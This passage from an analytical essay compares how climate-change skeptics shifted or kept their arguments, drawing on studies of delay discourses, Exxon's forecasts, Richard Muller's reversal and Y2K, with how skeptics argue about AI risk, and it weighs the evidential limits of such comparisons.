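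John Cook, who helped create the model, described the change as a retreat, as the critics did. According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate, he said that denying the science had become "untenable", so opponents were "strategically shifting" to attacking solutions.

The details fit that story only partly, because the channels did not generally stop disputing the science. Almost the whole drop came from the claim that warming isn't happening, which fell by 34.3 percentage points. The largest part of that fall was in arguments citing cold weather, which the channels had mostly stopped making. The claim that people aren't the cause fell by 0.8 points.

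The share of claims that are old denial can also fall while their number stays the same. Suppose the channels made 100 claims in 2018, 65 of them old denial, and 217 claims in 2023, 30 percent of them old denial. Both years would then have about 65 old denial claims. The center says the total number of claims rose over the period, but it based its analysis on shares, so its headline result doesn't show that people stopped making the old claims.

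The people making the claims also changed. The psychologist Jordan Peterson rarely posted climate denial until 2021, when he began publishing a lot of it, mostly of the newer kind. His arrival would have changed the totals even if nobody else had changed their arguments. BlazeTV is a better example of a source that changed. Its founder, Glenn Beck, said in 2010 that there had been no warming for over a decade. More recently, he has attacked climate experts for failed predictions and denied that climate change caused any wildfires. He could make both newer claims without accepting that the planet has warmed, so even Beck may have added arguments without giving one up.

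Two researchers checked 600 excerpts, and both agreed with the model's label on 78 percent of them. They could see the label when deciding, which may have made them more likely to agree. The word "new" is also misleading, because think tanks had been attacking solutions and scientists for at least twenty years.

### Congress added arguments and kept the old ones

The most recent study, *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech* (Coan, Malla and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to sort 110,837 paragraphs about climate from speeches in the US Congress between 1994 and 2024. Speeches during the Biden administration were about five times as likely to attack climate solutions as those of the mid-2000s. The study found no sharp decline in denial of the science, which had never been very common in the speeches and continued while arguments for delay grew rapidly.

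In 2009, as Congress debated the emissions bill, several kinds of claims became much more common at the same time. Members said that the bill would cost too much, that the science was unreliable, that the planet wasn't warming, and that people weren't warming it. This looks like the tobacco companies' simultaneous use of "no proof" and "everyone knew". But a tobacco company was a single speaker and Congress has hundreds, so a member who thought the bill too expensive isn't responsible for a colleague who thought the planet was cooling.

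The official record of Congress names every speaker, so researchers could check whether the same members made incompatible claims or dropped old ones. Coan and colleagues instead reported the trend for Congress as a whole and looked at which members were most likely to argue against climate action. Party had by far the largest effect, with Republicans about 12 times as likely as Democrats to make these arguments. Fossil fuel jobs had a weaker effect, although Democrats from coal-producing West Virginia made these arguments much more often than Democrats from other states. Either self-interest or a sincere belief that a policy would ruin their voters could explain this difference.

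*Foundations of climate change denial*, a review of several large studies, similarly concludes that the older themes "remain prominent but continually evolve" and that attacks on scientists' integrity came later.

Opponents of climate action mostly added new arguments while keeping the old ones. Andrew Ng did something similar when he began saying that AI models were quite safe while still saying that human-level AI was decades away. His two arguments can both be true, but a group that keeps saying both "the planet isn't warming" and "the sun is warming it" contradicts itself.

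### Arguments for delay

Many people who oppose climate policies accept that climate change is real. In *Discourses of climate delay*, Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020) listed 12 arguments that such people use to justify doing little. They based the list on their experience as social scientists, then refined it using testimony to the Massachusetts legislature and news coverage from several countries. They sorted the arguments into four groups, each a discouraging answer to a different question.

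People make arguments of the same shape about AI:

| Group | Question | Example about climate | Similar argument about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect responsibility | Is it our job to act? | Other countries emit more | A regulator would handicap the United States against China (Sacks) |
| Push modest solutions | Do we need major changes? | New technology will soon cut emissions | Ordinary engineering will make AI safe (LeCun) |
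| Emphasize the downsides | Is action worth its cost? | Climate policy hurts poor families | Licensing would shut out small companies (Ng) |
| Surrender | Can we still succeed? | It's too late | Nobody can stop AI development |

The resemblance doesn't make the AI arguments wrong. Lamb and colleagues say that arguments for delay often contain partial truths and that people may make them in good faith. Climate policies can hurt poor families, for example, and countries can gain by letting others pay to cut emissions. Their list is also so broad that it covers most of the reasons anyone could give against any expensive policy, including a bad one.

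Their account of when a fair concern becomes an excuse is more useful. They object to people who count the costs of acting and ignore the harm from not acting. That objection doesn't apply to Ng, who estimated the risk of extinction at one in ten million. If he were right, almost any burdensome regulation would be a poor way to reduce that risk. The dispute with him is about the estimate, and calling his argument a delay tactic doesn't settle it.

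Supporters of climate action can also delay it. *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay* (Stern, 2020) points out that some insist on transforming society and refuse smaller steps. Similarly, someone who wanted a complete halt to AI development might oppose a law requiring modest safety tests, and end up with neither the halt nor the tests.

### Exxon's forecasts

Counting how often people make an argument can't show whether they believe it. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) addresses that question by comparing what the company's scientists predicted with what its executives told the public. It identifies 16 temperature projections in company memos and scientific papers from 1977 to 2003. Exxon's scientists produced 12 of these with models they built or ran themselves, often with academic colleagues, and took the other four from outside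 research.

The researchers checked each projection against the warming that followed. Ten of the 16 (63 percent) matched it within the margin of error. Some projections were high and low versions of the same forecast, and when the researchers counted each graph or table only once, 10 of 12 (83 percent) matched. On average, the company's scientists expected 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as independent scientists did.

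Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its errors with those of someone who predicted no warming at all:

skill = 1 − (typical error of the projection ÷ typical error of predicting no change).

A perfect projection scores 100 percent, and one no better than predicting no change scores zero. One projection, from a 1982 briefing that Exxon marked as proprietary, scored 82 percent, so its typical error was less than a fifth of the error from predicting no warming.

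In 2000 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that nobody understood the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions". The company's scientists had been reporting such predictions to managers since the late 1970s and making their own since the early 1980s. They had also predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. In 2005 Raymond told a television interviewer that scientists still could not determine whether people were causing the warming. In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, said the main causes of climate change remained uncertain.

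This comes close to the pattern that the appeals court accepted as evidence of fraud in the tobacco case. But nobody at Exxon could be sure in 1982 how accurate the forecasts would be, and the researchers know only because they could look back from 2019. The company also did not keep all of this work secret, since its scientists published some of their forecasts in journals. Two of the three researchers have given expert help in lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns urging investors to sell their oil shares. They disclose this, and anyone can check their comparison against the temperature record.

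From 2000 to 2013, Exxon's executives kept making much the same argument, that the science was too uncertain, while the evidence against it grew. Critics looking only for moved goalposts would have missed them. A skeptic who repeats one argument for thirteen years may be less honest than one who switches. The sign of Exxon's dishonesty was the gap between its research and its public statements. The closest equivalent for AI would be a company whose own researchers forecast serious misbehavior while its chief executive told the public that nobody could predict such things.

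### Richard Muller changed his conclusion

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, is a climate skeptic who openly changed his position. The Christian Science Monitor's *Prominent climate change denier now admits he was wrong* describes him as a long-standing critic of mainstream climate science. He thought earlier studies of the temperature record had problems serious enough to cast doubt on whether the planet was warming at all. So he helped found Berkeley Earth to reanalyze the record, using 14.4 million land temperature readings, according to NCSE's *A converted skeptic*.

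In *The Conversion of a Climate-Change Skeptic*, published in the *New York Times*, Muller (2012) wrote that he had concluded the previous year that warming was real and that earlier estimates of its rate were correct. He now also concluded that people were "almost entirely the cause", and he called his change of view a "total turnaround".

Muller did several things that a goalpost mover avoids. He raised a specific objection that data could settle, then collected the data. When the results contradicted him, he said so in a widely read newspaper and made clear what he used to think. Most importantly, he changed his conclusion. A goalpost mover could have accepted the temperature record and found another reason to say that people weren't responsible.

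For about a year, though, an outsider could have mistaken him for a goalpost mover. In 2011 he had accepted that the planet was warming but had not yet announced that people were causing it, which matched the second stage of the supposed retreat. Unlike a goalpost mover, he kept investigating and reported the next unwelcome answer too. Observers may be unable to tell an honest skeptic from a goalpost mover until they see how he responds to further evidence.

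The project's funding makes Muller's change of mind more convincing. Much of the money came from the Charles Koch Charitable Foundation, which the Monitor says had a considerable history of supporting groups that deny climate change. If he had wanted to please this donor, he would have reached a different result.

He was not a model scientist in every respect. Hundreds of climate scientists had reached the same conclusions years earlier, and he would have been right sooner if he had trusted them. He also announced his results before the papers behind them were published, as the journalist Andrew Revkin noted in an article excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *'Converted' Skeptic*.

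Muller also did not accept every claim made by people worried about climate change. Physics Today's *"Converted skeptic" physicist influences New York Times on climate science* (2013) reports that he thought climate change might mean fewer destructive tornadoes, not more. This doubt was separate from his doubts about warming, so he could keep it after giving those up. He also left open how people should respond. He ended his article by calling agreement on "what can and should be done" the difficult part still to come, although he said in an interview soon afterward that people needed to act.

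AI skeptics could do what Muller did. Those who think researchers exaggerate AI's misbehavior by testing it in artificial situations could say which tests would be fair, run them with people on the other side and publish whatever they find. Ng's experiment with the pretend nuclear function was a small step in this direction, but nearly everyone expected GPT-4 to pass, so Ng had less chance of being proved wrong than Muller did.

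### Warming is easier to measure than misalignment

Muller could settle his doubts by checking more than a century of thermometer readings. Anyone who denied the warming had to explain away both those readings and a well-developed theory. Physicists had known since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide traps heat, and by 1982 Exxon's own scientists could use this to forecast how much the planet would warm.

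People who worry about losing control of AI have no equivalent of the temperature record. Instrumental convergence predicts that capable systems will tend to seek resources, but it doesn't give a number that anyone can check against measurements. The most worrying systems don't exist yet, so both sides have to extrapolate from weaker ones. Climate scientists extrapolate too, but the physics of the atmosphere will be the same in 2050, while engineers may be building AI in a completely different way by then.

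This difference makes honest disagreement about AI much more likely. But a skeptic would be wrong to treat the lack of a mature theory as reassurance, because without one nobody can calculate that the risk is as low as one in ten million.

People can measure how fast AI's abilities improve, so evidence against the too-distant argument can accumulate like temperature readings. But no measurement taken today can settle whether ordinary engineering will align much stronger systems. Skeptics who switched from the too-distant argument to the engineering one therefore moved to a claim that is harder to check. That is convenient for them, but the dispute was bound to turn to alignment once people accepted that capable AI was coming.

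### Why the famous examples mislead

Tobacco and climate change became the best-known cases of dismissed warnings largely because the dangers were real. If smoking had turned out to be harmless, few historians would study how cigarette companies defended it in the 1950s. Someone who compares AI skeptics with these cases is choosing from a list that omits most people who correctly dismissed a warning.

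An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose that experts issue 100 warnings of disaster, of which 10 are correct, and that skeptics change their argument in half of all cases, whether or not the danger is real. They then change their argument for 5 correct warnings and 45 mistaken ones. If the public remembers every correct warning but only a tenth of the mistaken ones, it will remember about 5 of each. It will conclude that the danger is real about half the time when skeptics change their argument, although the true figure is 10 percent.

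The same problem limits what we can infer about motives from the examples. Historians could read the tobacco companies' memos largely because smokers became ill and lawsuits followed. When a product turns out to be safe, nobody sues and the memos usually stay private. Executives in safe industries may have planned their publicity just as cynically, and executives who honestly changed their minds would rarely become famous for it.

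Skeptics choose examples that favor their case too. LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made extremely safe. They never made hydrogen airships that safe, and companies stopped carrying passengers in them. To learn much from history, we would need a list of technologies or warnings that someone had compiled without knowing how each one turned out.

Even with such a list, it would not always be clear who had been right. In the 1990s, many computers stored years as two digits, so they would have treated 2000 as 1900. Experts warned that power, banking and transport could fail, and companies and governments around the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, by most estimates. When 2000 arrived, very little went wrong. People still disagree about whether the experts had exaggerated the danger or the repairs had worked.

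The quiet New Year did little to settle whether the danger had been exaggerated or the repairs had worked, because people on both sides had reason to expect it. If someone who thought the danger was exaggerated gave a 99 percent chance of few serious failures, and someone who trusted the repairs gave 90 percent, the likelihood ratio is only 1.1. The result did count heavily against anyone who had predicted chaos despite the repairs.

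Better evidence comes from countries that did less. Skeptics point out that Italy and some other countries started late, spent relatively little and had few serious problems. Defenders of the repairs reply that these countries relied less on vulnerable computers and used software that foreign suppliers had already fixed. Both could be partly right, since engineers repaired many real faults, and companies probably spent a lot on systems that would have worked anyway.

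The argument about AI could end the same way. If AI becomes very powerful and nothing terrible happens, skeptics will say the danger was never serious, and people who worked on alignment will say they prevented it. Comparing similar systems with and without protection would help show which explanation is right. In 1999 engineers could set an unrepaired computer's clock forward and see what failed, although they couldn't do that to a whole country. AI developers can run a model with and without its safeguards, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face incident. If they let outsiders repeat such tests and publish the results, there will later be some record of what the safeguards prevented, at least for the systems that developers could test safely.
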